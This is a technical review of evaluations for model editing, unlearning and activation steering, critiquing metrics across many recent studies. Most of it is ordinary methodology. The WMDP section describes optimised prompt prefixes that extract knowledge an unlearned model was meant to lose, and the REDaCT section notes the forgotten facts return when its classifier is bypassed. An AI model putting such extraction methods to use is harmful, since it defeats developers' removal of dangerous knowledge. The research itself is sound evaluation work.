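One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. In the negation test, the prompt becomes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and the model should no longer output "English". In the fact-checking test, the model must label the claim that her mother tongue is English as true or false. The table gives the results for MEMIT.

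| Model and dataset | New answer, ordinary prompt | New answer, negated prompt | New statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Multi-Counterfact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Multi-Counterfact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
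| Qwen2.5 7B, Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |

Liu and colleagues argue that the editing methods exploit shortcuts, much as an adversarial attack makes an image classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. They think the edit ties the subject's name directly to the new answer, so the words between them have little effect. As further evidence, they edited models with the negated sentence, "is not English", and then tested them with the ordinary prompt. After MEMIT edits on Multi-Counterfact, Llama 3 still gave the new answer 81.5% of the time.

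The negation result also has a simpler explanation. These editors act on the activations at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Darrieux". The model processes text from left to right, so those activations are the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, and the edit inserts the same value in both cases. Only the later layers can take the negation into account. An unedited model must also do this for facts it learned in training, but the study does not report how well it does so, which makes it hard to tell how much of the failure comes from editing. The claim that every method collapses on all four datasets is also too strong, since the edited models rarely gave the new answer to negated prompts on Wiki-Counterfact.

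The fact-checking test is better evidence, because people who use an edited model will often need the fact in a different form, but it also has weaknesses. The scoring excludes statements that the model labelled true both before and after the edit but keeps those that changed from true to false, which lowers the score slightly. After 2,000 edits, a model might also have become more likely to answer "false" in general. Testing the old fact as well would detect this, since a successfully edited model should label as false the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is French. The drop also doesn't occur in every case. With a newer editor called AlphaEdit, Llama 3 gave the new answer on 65.4% of the Wiki-Counterfact prompts and labelled 65.8% of the new statements true.

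### The new answer present and the old one absent

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule for free generation. The model writes up to 50 tokens, and the edit succeeds only if the new answer appears and the old one does not. An edit therefore fails if the model starts with the new answer and then returns to the old one.

The paper also tests edits with a sentence in front of the prompt, as would happen in a conversation. In one example, an edit moves Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon, and the prompt follows a question about who is in charge of developing the iPhone. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B passed on 90.9% of prompts with no sentence in front. The rate fell to 72.7% when the sentence mentioned something related to the old answer and to 46.4% when it mentioned the old answer itself. The paper's own editor, CoRE,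 trains each edit with several different openings and penalises differences between the resulting activations. It scored 92.4%, 83.1% and 55.4% on the same three tests.

This rule can still misjudge an answer. "Tim Cook left Apple to work for Amazon" fails, although it agrees with the edit, while "Tim Cook works for Amazon, which makes the iPhone" passes, although the claim about the iPhone is false. The rule gives a stricter hit rate, but it doesn't measure whether the rest of the answer is right.

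### Other abilities after many edits

Yang and colleagues cite studies from 2024, including *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* and *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, which found that editing can seriously worsen a model's performance on other tasks.

The paper's own experiment with 1,000 successive edits produced similar damage. When the models generated answers freely, average success on the edited questions fell to about 9%. FT-M did best at 40.5%, and the other methods averaged under 3%. But FT-M also changed most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. Only 20.4% of those answers stayed the same for Mistral, 7.2% for Llama 2 and 0.4% for Llama 3. GRACE left every unrelated answer unchanged but got only about 2% of the edited questions right.

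Later edits can also erase earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches of 20, success on the first batch started high and fell sharply as they applied the later batches.

Newer results are more mixed. Park and colleagues tested general abilities, including programming on LiveCodeBench problems, after 1,000 edits. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B.

| Editor | New answer given, old one absent | TriviaQA | MMLU | LiveCodeBench |
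|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 63.9% | 66.9% | 13.3% |
| MEMIT | 90.9% | 57.1% | 63.4% | 13.0% |
| PMET | 79.1% | 57.9% | 64.8% | 13.4% |
| CoRE | 92.4% | 58.1% | 63.8% | 13.2% |
| EMMET | 94.2% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 0.0% |
| FT-M | 73.7% | 6.6% | 44.0% | 0.0% |

EMMET has the highest edit success in the table, but the model it produces can no longer solve any of the programming problems, so edit success alone is a poor basis for choosing an editor.

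MEMIT, PMET and CoRE caused no observable loss in programming, but the unedited model solves only 13.3% of these problems, so the test would miss many smaller kinds of damage. All three editors lowered the TriviaQA score by about 6 points, which suggests that they harmed the model's recall of facts more than its coding. Results also vary by model. FT-M reduced Llama 3's programming score to zero, but Mistral 7B scored 7.3% after FT-M editing, slightly above its unedited 6.7%.

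MEMIT did well here but failed almost completely in the Mirage experiment, where the model also received 1,000 edits. One likely reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues made one edit at a time in their main test, and they found that MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in a single batch. A developer who corrects facts as users report them can't always wait for a large batch.

The SCAN editor avoids this accumulation by leaving the original weights alone. Liu and colleagues store each edit as a change to a few features in a transcoder, the kind of sparse replacement network described in the previous section. When a new prompt arrives, the method compares its active features, V_B, with those of each stored edit, V_A:

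J = (number of features in both V_A and V_B) / (number of features in either)

If an edit involves six features, the prompt activates five and they share four, then J = 4/7, or 0.57. The method applies the edit only if J is above a threshold, so the model should process most ordinary questions as it did before the edit. Liu and colleagues report that MMLU and GSM8K scores held up after 3,000 edits, while scores under other methods declined and eventually collapsed. Setting the threshold is hard because a method that rarely applies its edits protects old abilities but also fails to use the new facts, as GRACE's results show.

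### Changed functions in programming libraries

Editing would be especially useful for code models, because library APIs (the functions that libraries offer to programmers) change after training ends. If a function gets a new name or needs a new input, a model that learned the old version will write programs that fail.

*CodeUpdateArena* (2024) counts a program as correct only if it passes every test with the updated function and fails at least one with the old function. The second condition excludes programs that pass without using the update, since they would pass with either version.

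In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) tested seven editing methods on three models of about 7 billion parameters. They ran the models' programs in an environment where they had changed Python's own functions. For example, "max" returned both the largest value and its position. They invented all 140 changes, so the models couldn't have learned them in training. Each model wrote five programs per problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one passed.

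To see whether models adopted the changes, the researchers looked at problems where the unedited model had used the function that was later changed. After a single edit with one of the three least damaging methods (GRACE, a variant called A-GRACE and a fine-tuning method called FT-L), the models solved between 34% and 48% of these problems, but they used the changed function correctly on only 13% to 19% of them. The other successes were workarounds, such as sorting a list to find its largest value. A workaround is a working program and may satisfy the user, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything from the edit.

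The researchers also wrote ten problems that can't be solved without the changed function. No edited model solved more than two, whichever editor was used. Ten problems are too few to rank the editors, but the results suggest that edited models rarely really adopt the change.

The next table shows whether the models could still solve problems that involve only unchanged functions. It gives the average share solved across the three models.

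| Editor | After one edit | After successive edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 89% | 89% |
| A-GRACE | 89% | 32% |
| FT-L | 87% | 36% |
| MALMEN | 65% | 0% |
| PMET | 58% | 0% |
| ROME | 52% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 49% | 0% |

The unedited models score 100%, which suggests that the researchers kept only problems these models had already solved. If so, the unedited models would also score somewhat below 100% on a second run, and the losses of 11 to 13 points after one edit may be partly noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the much larger losses of 35 to 51 points. Successive edits with PMET left one model writing "def" over and over. Python accepts such a string as a variable name, so every problem had an output that compiled, but none had one that worked.

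Edits based on real library changes have received less demanding tests. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, edited three small code models to replace outdated functions, such as PyTorch's "torch.svd", with their successors. In each test, the model completed one line of code, and they checked whether the line contained the new function's name and whether it exactly matched the original programmer's line. They did not run the completed code, because writing tests for more than 3,000 examples would have been difficult.

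AdaLoRA, the best existing editor in the study, often changed unrelated completions too. The study therefore introduced AdaLoRA-L, which first measures how strongly each layer's weights affect the prediction of each new function. It then edits the layers that matter mainly for one function and leaves alone those that matter for all of them. With this method, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B wrote the new function name in 98.2% of the edited examples and matched the whole line exactly in 63.9%. On different code that needed the same function, the figures were 74.3% and 21.4%. The share of working lines could be anywhere between the two measures, because a line with different variable names may work despite failing the exact match, and a line with the right function name may have the wrong inputs.

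Lin and colleagues did run programs to check for wider damage, using the 164 HumanEval problems:

| Model | Unedited | AdaLoRA | AdaLoRA-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 46.9% | 36.6% | 46.3% |
| CodeGemma 2B | 31.1% | 23.7% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 29.9% | 26.2% | 29.3% |

AdaLoRA-L changed the number of problems each model solved by only one, so it caused no observable loss, although 164 problems are too few to rule out a loss of several points. With AdaLoRA, Qwen solved 17 fewer problems. The two editors put the new name in 98.2% and 98.1% of the edited examples, so that measure alone would not have revealed the difference.

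Developers can also correct outdated functions without editing the model. One tool scans the output for old names, substitutes the new name and has the model rewrite the rest of the line. On unfamiliar code, this put the right name in 97.2% of Qwen's lines, compared with 74.3% for AdaLoRA-L, and left unrelated completions almost unchanged. However, it took about twice as long per completion. It also matched the whole line in only 22.8% of the edited examples, perhaps because the model still had to fill in the inputs from what it knew about the old function.

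## Unlearning: what is forgotten and what else is lost

An edit replaces an old answer with a new one, so an evaluator can check for the new answer. Unlearning often leaves no particular answer to check for. The model should do worse on questions about the target knowledge, but so would a broken model. Suppose a developer removes knowledge of nerve agents and the model's score on a chemistry test falls from 80% to 60%. Some of the questions it now gets wrong may be about nerve agents, but others may be about pesticide poisoning, which doctors need to understand.

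Ren and colleagues define the ideal result as a model retrained from the start without the forget set. On any test, that definition splits a loss into two parts:

intended loss = original model's score − retrained model's score

unintended loss = retrained model's score − unlearned model's score

Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score on a chemistry test from 80% to 60%. If a model retrained without the target data would score 74%, then 6 of the 20 lost points are intended and the other 14 are damage. Retraining a large model costs too much to do routinely, so most researchers use one test for the target knowledge and another for everything else. They then have to decide which test should include the questions about pesticides.

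### Forgetting copied code

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, picked 100 files from a public code collection to stand in for copyrighted code. They trained CodeLlama-7B until it had memorised the files, then tried to make it forget them. To measure forgetting, they gave the model the first half of each file and compared its continuation with the real second half:

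forget quality = 1 − BLEU

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Low similarity is a sensible goal here because copyright protects a program's wording, not the idea behind it. But an empty reply also shares nothing with the original file, so it gets the maximum score of 1.

Four existing methods reached a forget quality of about 90%, but utility, measured as the pass rate on HumanEval, fell by more than 60%. The unlearned models often refused to write code, repeated line breaks or wrote code with broken syntax. All of these failures raise the forgetting score on the copied files.

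The experiment may make the older methods look worse than they need to be. The researchers chose each method's learning rate by forget quality alone, so they could have selected a rate that badly damaged the model. They also ran the methods without a retain set. But a second test suggests that gentler settings would not have solved the problem. It excluded broken models by covering only versions that kept at least 60% of the original coding performance. The older methods' versions still had not forgotten the files very well. When the prompt included a piece of a forgotten file, their outputs had a similarity above 0.3 to the original.

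Gradient ascent is destructive partly because it has no stopping point. It lowers the logarithm of the text's probability, which has no minimum, so training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), one of the four methods, weakens the push as the text becomes less likely. If r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, the strength of the push relative to gradient ascent is

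2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r = 1 and the strength is 1. With β = 0.1, as in this experiment, the strength falls to about 0.02 once the text is 10²⁰ times less likely. But NPO still doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so the lost probability can go to any token, including a line break.

The paper's own method, PROD, does specify an alternative. For each token of the forgotten text, it does the following:

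1. Record the original model's probabilities for the next token, such as 0.60 for "total", 0.24 for "sum", 0.10 for "result" and 0.06 for "count".
2. Set the probability of the token in the forgotten text, here "total", to zero and scale up the rest, which gives 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.
3. Keep only the most likely tokens that together reach 0.8. This drops "count" and leaves "sum" with 0.71 and "result" with 0.29.
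4. Train the model towards these probabilities.

The training therefore has a fixed end point, and it favours tokens that were already plausible under the original model. In the test with pieces of forgotten files, PROD's outputs had a similarity of only about 0.05 to the originals. Three developers compared outputs without knowing which method had produced them, and they preferred PROD's 76% to 92% of the time, depending on the rival method. They commonly complained that the other methods' outputs were empty or messy.

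PROD's overall improvement is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues report an average gain of 124% over the best older method, on a score for how often a method's results match or beat others on forgetting and utility together. The gains were about 173% for copied code, 187% for insecure code and 12% for outdated library functions. On the library task, the "forgetting" score is the share of completions that exactly match a valid function, so a broken model would score close to zero. PROD's advantage was smallest on this task, the only one where nonsense can't get a good forgetting score. Jiang and colleagues instead link the differences between tasks to the length of the text that the model must forget, which is shortest for library functions, but both factors could matter.

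### Erasing passwords and keys

Many deletion requests cover only part of a file. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to remove only the sensitive details, such as email addresses, passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to online services. A scanning tool found such details in about 18% of 5.3 million training files. Two small code models had memorised sensitive details from about 7% of the files.

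Their method, CodeEraser, separates each secret s from the surrounding code c. In a line that sets a user's email to "daniel@gmail.com" and password to "ABC", the address and the password are s, and the rest of the line is c. Training then minimises

L = L_GA(s) + γL_LM(c) + λL_KL

The first term makes the secret less likely, and the second makes the surrounding code more likely. The third moves the model's predictions for the secret away from the original model's and keeps its predictions on a retain set close to the original's. The weights are γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

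The next table gives HumanEval results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after unlearning the secrets in 32 files. The constrained version of gradient ascent uses a similar third term but targets each whole file.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.07% | 73.61% | 77.23% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 40.67% | 53.81% | 57.63% | 71.44% |
| Constrained gradient ascent | 48.54% | 64.70% | 69.59% | 85.83% |
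| CodeEraser | 61.65% | 73.41% | 76.69% | 99.99% |

The 99.99% is an average of three ratios: 100.95% for pass@1, 99.73% for pass@5 and 99.30% for pass@10. The small gain in pass@1, about one problem out of 164, cancels the two small losses, so the average doesn't mean that the model kept 99.99% of its abilities.

HumanEval can detect large, general damage. Gradient ascent on whole files reduced the model's first-attempt successes by a third, and CodeEraser clearly avoided a loss of that size. The test is much less useful for a weak model. CodeParrot's average retention was 89%, but it originally solved only about 4% of the problems on the first attempt, so its pass@1 fell by the equivalent of less than one problem.

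HumanEval is also a poor test of the code that unlearning is most likely to damage. Its problems require short Python functions, whereas secrets tend to appear in settings files and login code. An unlearned model might solve every HumanEval problem and still write a broken settings file or put nonsense where a placeholder belongs. A more direct test would be to give the model each forgotten file up to the secret and check whether it continues with valid code and a harmless placeholder.

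The definition of forgetting may be too lenient as well. After unlearning with CodeEraser, one model, CodeGen-350M, could still predict 45% of the tokens in the secrets under teacher forcing. The secrets counted as forgotten because the limit was 49%, the model's accuracy on ordinary code it had never seen. A random key should be much harder to guess than ordinary code, although parts of an email address, such as "gmail.com", are predictable. Qwen's accuracy on the secrets fell from 96% to 8%, so the choice of limit matters less for Qwen.

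Larger requests also did more damage. When Chu and colleagues removed secrets from 256 or 512 files at once, CodeParrot's pass@5 and pass@10 dropped noticeably. They leave larger deletions, such as 10,000 files, to future work.

### Removing coding ability on purpose

Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, tried to remove Llama 3 8B Instruct's programming ability while keeping its mathematical ability. The forget set was the model's own solutions to MBPP problems. They used these solutions to train a small add-on to the weights, then subtracted it from the model. To repair the damage, they used the GSM8K mathematics training problems to train a second add-on and added it to the model. They then subtracted coding again.

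The table compares the paper's method with two others. RMU, introduced with the WMDP benchmark, pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards random values. The simple subtraction method uses existing solutions and has no repair step.

| Method | MBPP programs correct | GSM8K answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| RMU | 20.6% | 74.6% |
| Simple subtraction | 1.9% | 65.2% |
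| Reveal and Release | 0.3% | 65.1% |

Xie and colleagues say that their method preserves mathematical ability, but it lowered the model's mathematics score by 9.3 points, or one eighth of its correct answers. The drop is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Their rule for choosing how much to subtract accepts any setting that removes at least 90% of the coding score, however much mathematical ability is lost. RMU did no measurable harm to mathematics, but the model could still solve a fifth of the programming problems, so RMU failed if the goal is a model that cannot write code at all.

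Mathematics was also the best-protected ability, because the retain set came from the same collection as the test. Skills with no retain data, such as following a recipe or filling in a spreadsheet formula, could have suffered more. An MBPP score near zero doesn't show whether the model can no longer understand programs or has only stopped writing them in a form that the tests can run. If the unlearning was not meant to remove that understanding, losing it would be a side effect.

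A second experiment in the same paper tested abilities closer to the target. The researchers tried to stop the model from identifying people's names in a text without affecting its ability to identify organisations, concepts, places and dates. Performance on people fell from 0.54 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance on organisations, concepts and places improved slightly, while dates fell from 0.72 to 0.70. With simple subtraction, however, performance on organisations fell from 0.45 to 0.16. These neighbouring abilities were also in the retain set, but measuring each one separately at least shows where the damage is.

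### Choosing, naming or writing the answer

Whether a model seems to have forgotten something can depend on how it has to answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested the model Zephyr-7B before unlearning, after RMU and after NPO. They used 100 questions from each of the three WMDP subjects and scored the answers in three formats:

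- Choose: the correct letter must be more probable than the other three letters.
- Option: the correct letter must be more probable than every other token the model could write.
- Generate: the model must write out the text of the correct answer.

For each question, they searched for the shortest added text that would produce the correct answer, and counted a success when that text was short enough. The results therefore measure how easily a prompt can extract the answer, not ordinary accuracy.

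Both methods lowered the success rate only slightly in the choose format but a lot in the option format. In the generate format, RMU lowered it on biology and computer security, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

The choose and option formats give different results because their scoring differs. Suppose an unlearned model gives a line break a probability of 0.90, the correct letter B 0.04, and the letters A, C and D 0.02 each. The model passes in the choose format because it still ranks B above the other letters. It fails in the option format because the line break is more probable than B. A method that suppresses all four letters equally would look successful in the option format without changing which letter the model ranks highest.

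Feng and colleagues don't explain the results for written answers. RMU disturbs the activations that every later token depends on, so written answers unsurprisingly suffer. NPO only lowers the probability of particular training texts. In another experiment in the paper, those texts were multiple-choice questions. If the same model was used here, it may mainly have learned to avoid answering in that format, which could explain why its written answers weren't damaged, but not why they became easier to extract. Perhaps the added text can steer a destabilised model more easily. Nobody has tested this, and with 100 questions per subject, some of the rise may be noise.

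The same paper criticises the usual way of proving that an unlearned model still has the knowledge, which is to attack the model until it answers. In one attack from earlier research, an optimised prefix of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the biology questions to about 54% when it chose among letters, but accuracy was only 26% with written answers. The prefix itself may also supply answers. The researchers built one using a copy of a small Llama model that they had trained on the test questions, then gave the prefix to the original model, which had not unlearned anything. The original's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A successful attack is therefore weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, especially when it works in only one answer format.

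### Forgotten by name, recognised by description

Another way to vary the question is to leave out the name of what the model was supposed to forget. In ShadowBench, the model reads a description of an unnamed person and has to pick another fact about the same person. The wrong options describe people of the same gender, field and rough age, so the model can't easily eliminate them.

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) applied three unlearning methods to knowledge about Elon Musk. It kept only the questions that the original models answered correctly, so both models start at 100%. The second column gives word overlap with the correct answers to direct questions, and the last gives perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better.

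| Model and method | Direct answers about Musk | Indirect questions about Musk | Indirect questions about similar subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 0.311 | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.272 | 58.4% | 76.8% | 13.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0.282 | 68.8% | 73.7% | 11.6 |
| NPO | 0.112 | 64.9% | 75.8% | 34.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 0.288 | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
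| Gradient ascent | 0.099 | 38.9% | 48.4% | 57.5 |
| Gradient difference | 0.104 | 40.0% | 52.0% | 27.2 |
| NPO | 0.130 | 35.0% | 36.5% | 82.3 |

Maharjan and Liu argue that Qwen only appears to forget. After NPO, its direct answers about Musk overlap much less with the correct answers, but it still answers 65% of the indirect questions and writes Musk's name in its reasoning on 92% of them. When the researchers told it not to mention the name, its accuracy fell to 63% on a sample of questions it had previously got right, so writing the name probably helps it find the answer. The claim is weaker for the other two methods, because they barely reduced the overlap on direct questions.

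Llama lost more of the indirect associations, but it also lost much of its knowledge of similar subjects, and its perplexity rose sharply. After gradient ascent, Musk's name never appeared in its reasoning, which would look like complete forgetting without the other columns.

Subtracting the points lost on similar subjects from those lost on the target subject roughly measures selective forgetting. After NPO, Llama lost 65 points on Musk and 63.5 on similar subjects, so almost none of the loss was specific to Musk. Gradient difference was only slightly more selective on Qwen, which lost 31.2 points on Musk and 26.3 on similar subjects. Gradient ascent on Qwen was the most selective, with a gap of 18.4 points. Much of the apparent forgetting in both models was therefore general damage.

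A model that never read about Musk might still connect some of the facts by topic alone, for example by linking one futuristic technology company to another. There is no such model to compare against, so 65% doesn't mean that the unlearned model kept 65% of its knowledge about him. The same doubt applies to the tests on obscure people, where models still answered 60–90% of the questions after NPO without ever naming the person.

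### When the reasoning breaks down

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so they can reveal a fact they were trained to forget even when the final answer doesn't contain it. One earlier method, R²MU, is meant to remove the fact from both the reasoning and the answer by pushing the activations behind the relevant reasoning towards random values. In *REDaCT* (2026), Maccoby and Wang found that this usually left the model repeating fragments, without finishing its reasoning or giving an answer.

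They tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned about invented authors, and had a judge model sort each reply into one of four groups. The next table converts their percentages into counts for the largest forget set of 400 questions. Preference optimisation here means training the model to say that it doesn't know.

| Method | Reveals the fact | Invents another answer | Incoherent | Coherent refusal | Utility |
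|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 324 | 72 | 3 | 1 | 0.770 |
| Gradient difference | 359 | 39 | 2 | 0 | 0.717 |
| Preference optimisation | 334 | 26 | 12 | 28 | 0.660 |
| R²MU | 0 | 1 | 397 | 2 | 0.549 |
| REDaCT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0.786 |

R²MU and REDaCT both score 100% on the share of answers that don't reveal the fact, even though their replies are very different. An older measure of forgetting in the reasoning was even worse, because part of its score gave credit for any text that didn't resemble the original reasoning, so R²MU could get that credit by repeating a full stop 1,000 times.

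The table also shows that when gradient ascent did stop the model from revealing a fact, the model nearly always made up something else. A model that had never read about the author might do the same, so an invented answer can be consistent with successful forgetting. But it is still false, and a refusal would serve the user better.

REDaCT does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the model's reasoning one sentence at a time. At the first sentence that reveals a fact meant to be forgotten, REDaCT cuts the text and inserts a short series of learned vectors that make a refusal likely. The model then continues from there. This added 5.9% to response time on questions about those facts and 0.8% on others. Utility stayed within 0.016 of the original 0.787 on all three forget sets.

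The loss is small largely because REDaCT intervenes only when its classifier raises an alarm, and the classifier raised none on the retain set. The utility score is also a fairly weak measure, since it combines word overlap, similarity of meaning and variety, and includes no programming or mathematics problems. The facts are still in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the classifier can recover them. REDaCT suits a developer who controls access to the model, but it couldn't satisfy a legal order to delete the data from the weights.

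### Judging utility by a developer's release tests

In the scenario that Ren and colleagues describe, a developer receives a deletion request, runs unlearning and releases the updated model. Developers normally test an update before release, on skills such as programming, mathematics, foreign languages and software tool use. There is a good case for judging an unlearned model on the same tests, because utility is supposed to cover every input outside the forget set, and these tests come closer to that than HumanEval or a few questions about real authors. Using tests that the developer chose for other reasons also makes it harder to pick a benchmark on which a favoured method happens to do well.

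This would be difficult for most researchers. They usually can't run a company's private tests, and the small models they study would fail many of those tests even before unlearning, so a loss would be hard to detect. A developer who receives deletion requests every day might also find it too expensive to run every test for each request, and would probably have to process them in batches.

Release tests can also include questions about the knowledge being removed. If a developer removes dangerous biology, a lower score on a general biology exam may be partly intended. Someone would have to mark the affected questions before unlearning, because anyone who marks them afterwards could label an unwelcome loss as intended. A broad test may also include hardly any questions on topics close to the removed knowledge. A developer who removes knowledge of a dangerous virus would need extra questions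 about vaccines and ordinary infections, since a loss on those topics could be hidden in an average over thousands of unrelated tasks.

Small losses can also build up over repeated requests. If each round of unlearning removes 1% of the model's remaining performance, each release performs almost as well as the one before, but after 20 rounds the model has lost about 18%. The developer therefore needs to compare each new version with the model from before the first request.

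## Whole tasks: documents, coding agents and deployed models

A model may need many steps to finish a task. In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents for 10 to more than 200 turns per task. These agents are models that read files, run commands and edit code. Small risks can add up over that many turns, as they do in a program with many functions. If each turn carries an added 0.5% chance that steering causes a mistake that ruins the task unless repaired, steering ruins about 45% of 120-turn tasks when the agent repairs none of these mistakes, and about 6% when it repairs nine in ten.

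### Summaries and emails in a chosen style

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made 36 steering vectors for writing styles such as rhyme, sarcasm and bullet points in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose each vector's layer and strength on short questions, such as how to make good coffee. Among the settings that scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence, they took the one that produced the style most strongly. They then used the vectors on 125 summaries and 100 emails.

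Even on the short questions, some vectors produced very little of their target style or made the text incoherent. Formal tone and step-by-step structure worked well in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format worked badly. Many styles became weaker in the documents, especially in summaries, although tweet style became stronger. Some of this change may come from the scoring, because GPT-4.1-mini rated style on the short questions and GPT-4o on the documents.

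The researchers also combined vectors. The table shows average style and coherence scores, out of 100, for two vectors used at once on the short questions.

| Way of combining two vectors | Qwen: style / coherence | Llama: style / coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 / 36.8 | 56.5 / 56.0 |
| Apply at different layers | 49.9 / 40.5 | 53.0 / 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 / 47.9 | 52.3 / 65.0 |
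| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 / 97.0 | 46.2 / 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 / 75.9 | 49.2 / 87.6 |

Every method lowered the style score by at least 15 points compared with using one vector at a time. In the documents, style scores fell further with each added vector. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2.

Coherence in the documents rose as the researchers added vectors with the equal-length methods, but this is probably because the steering became weaker. If n vectors of length 1 are at right angles to each other, their average has length 1/√n, so the total push is

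α / √n

With four vectors, the combined push is half that of a single vector, and the push towards any one style is a quarter. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the strength needs to rise with the number of vectors, which would mean retuning it whenever that number changes.

None of the scores measures whether the documents served their purpose. As with the AxBench ratings, a summary with wrong facts could get full marks. The paper mentions that steering a model towards "evil" might put more invented facts into a summary, but the experiments don't count them. Checking steered and unsteered summaries against their sources would measure this. Some documents are easier to check, such as the agent-written travel plans in *Polished but Unresolved* (2026), which must meet several verifiable constraints. The study scores how many constraints a plan meets separately from how polished it looks.

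### Steering an agent to finish more tasks

Experiments on steered agents sometimes measure only one step. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a steering vector reliably changed which software tool a model picked from a menu. The model then filled in suitable inputs for the new tool. But an agent can pick the right tool and still fail the task.

Luan and colleagues measured finished tasks. They rebuilt an existing method called TACT, which finds one direction in the activations for overthinking and another for acting too much. If z is the agent's position along one of these directions, in standard deviations from its usual value, the "cap" version of TACT limits z to a band from −k to k. The "gate" version moves it only part of the way:

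z′ = z + λ(clip(z, −k, k) − z)

Here clip returns the nearest value inside the band. With k = 2 and λ = 0.5, a position of 3 becomes 2.5, and a position of 1 stays the same. The paper's own adaptive method chooses among eight settings at every turn. It chooses by predicting how each setting would change the activations, and it learns from the results of earlier tasks.

The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-27B completed. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench 2 consists of command-line tasks.

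| Steering | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| Cap, fixed setting | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| Gate, fixed setting | 57.0% | 30.3% |
| Cap, adaptive | 65.0% | 34.8% |
| Gate, adaptive | 63.0% | 32.6% |

These results suggest that steering can help an agent finish its work, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, so the fixed cap raised the number completed from 25 to 29. That gain, like DuoSteer's loss of four programs, is too small to be statistically significant. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and a 7-point gain on that many would be hard to explain by chance. However, all seven of the paper's scores on this benchmark are whole percentages, which would be unlikely with 500 tasks unless the researchers rounded them. If they ran only 100 tasks, and the outcome changed on 20% of them, the 95% interval for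 the gain would run from about −2 to +16 points.

The adaptive method also has the advantage of learning from whether each finished task succeeded. A deployed agent might not have this information, because outside a benchmark there is often no reliable test of success.

The best strength may also differ between tasks. Luan and colleagues tried five strengths of the gate on four tasks. At the strength TACT's developers recommend, the model solved one task that it failed at every other strength, but failed another that it solved at three of the others. Luan and colleagues ran each combination only once, so these differences could be chance.

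### No significant difference on 100 software tasks

The 2026 post *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* tested a vector that was not meant to affect coding ability. The researchers used 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B. One prompt in each pair said a script would check the answer, and the other said a person would evaluate it. They added the average difference in activations between the paired prompts at layer 36, at every token, to steer towards an automated grader, and subtracted it to steer towards a human grader.

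They then ran an agent on the first 100 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, with one attempt per task and one steering strength in each direction. The tasks came from 11 software projects, and they used hidden tests to score each attempt as a pass or fail. Pass rates did not differ significantly between the two directions.

This is weak evidence that the vector is harmless, because both agents in that comparison were steered. If both directions did equal damage, the pass rates would still match. This is plausible because steering in either direction slightly lowered the model's accuracy on competition mathematics. The sample is also small. If 20% of tasks had different results in the two conditions, the interval would be about 9 points either way, by the calculation in the section on arithmetic. More than 20% could easily have changed, since the model sampled its tokens at random.

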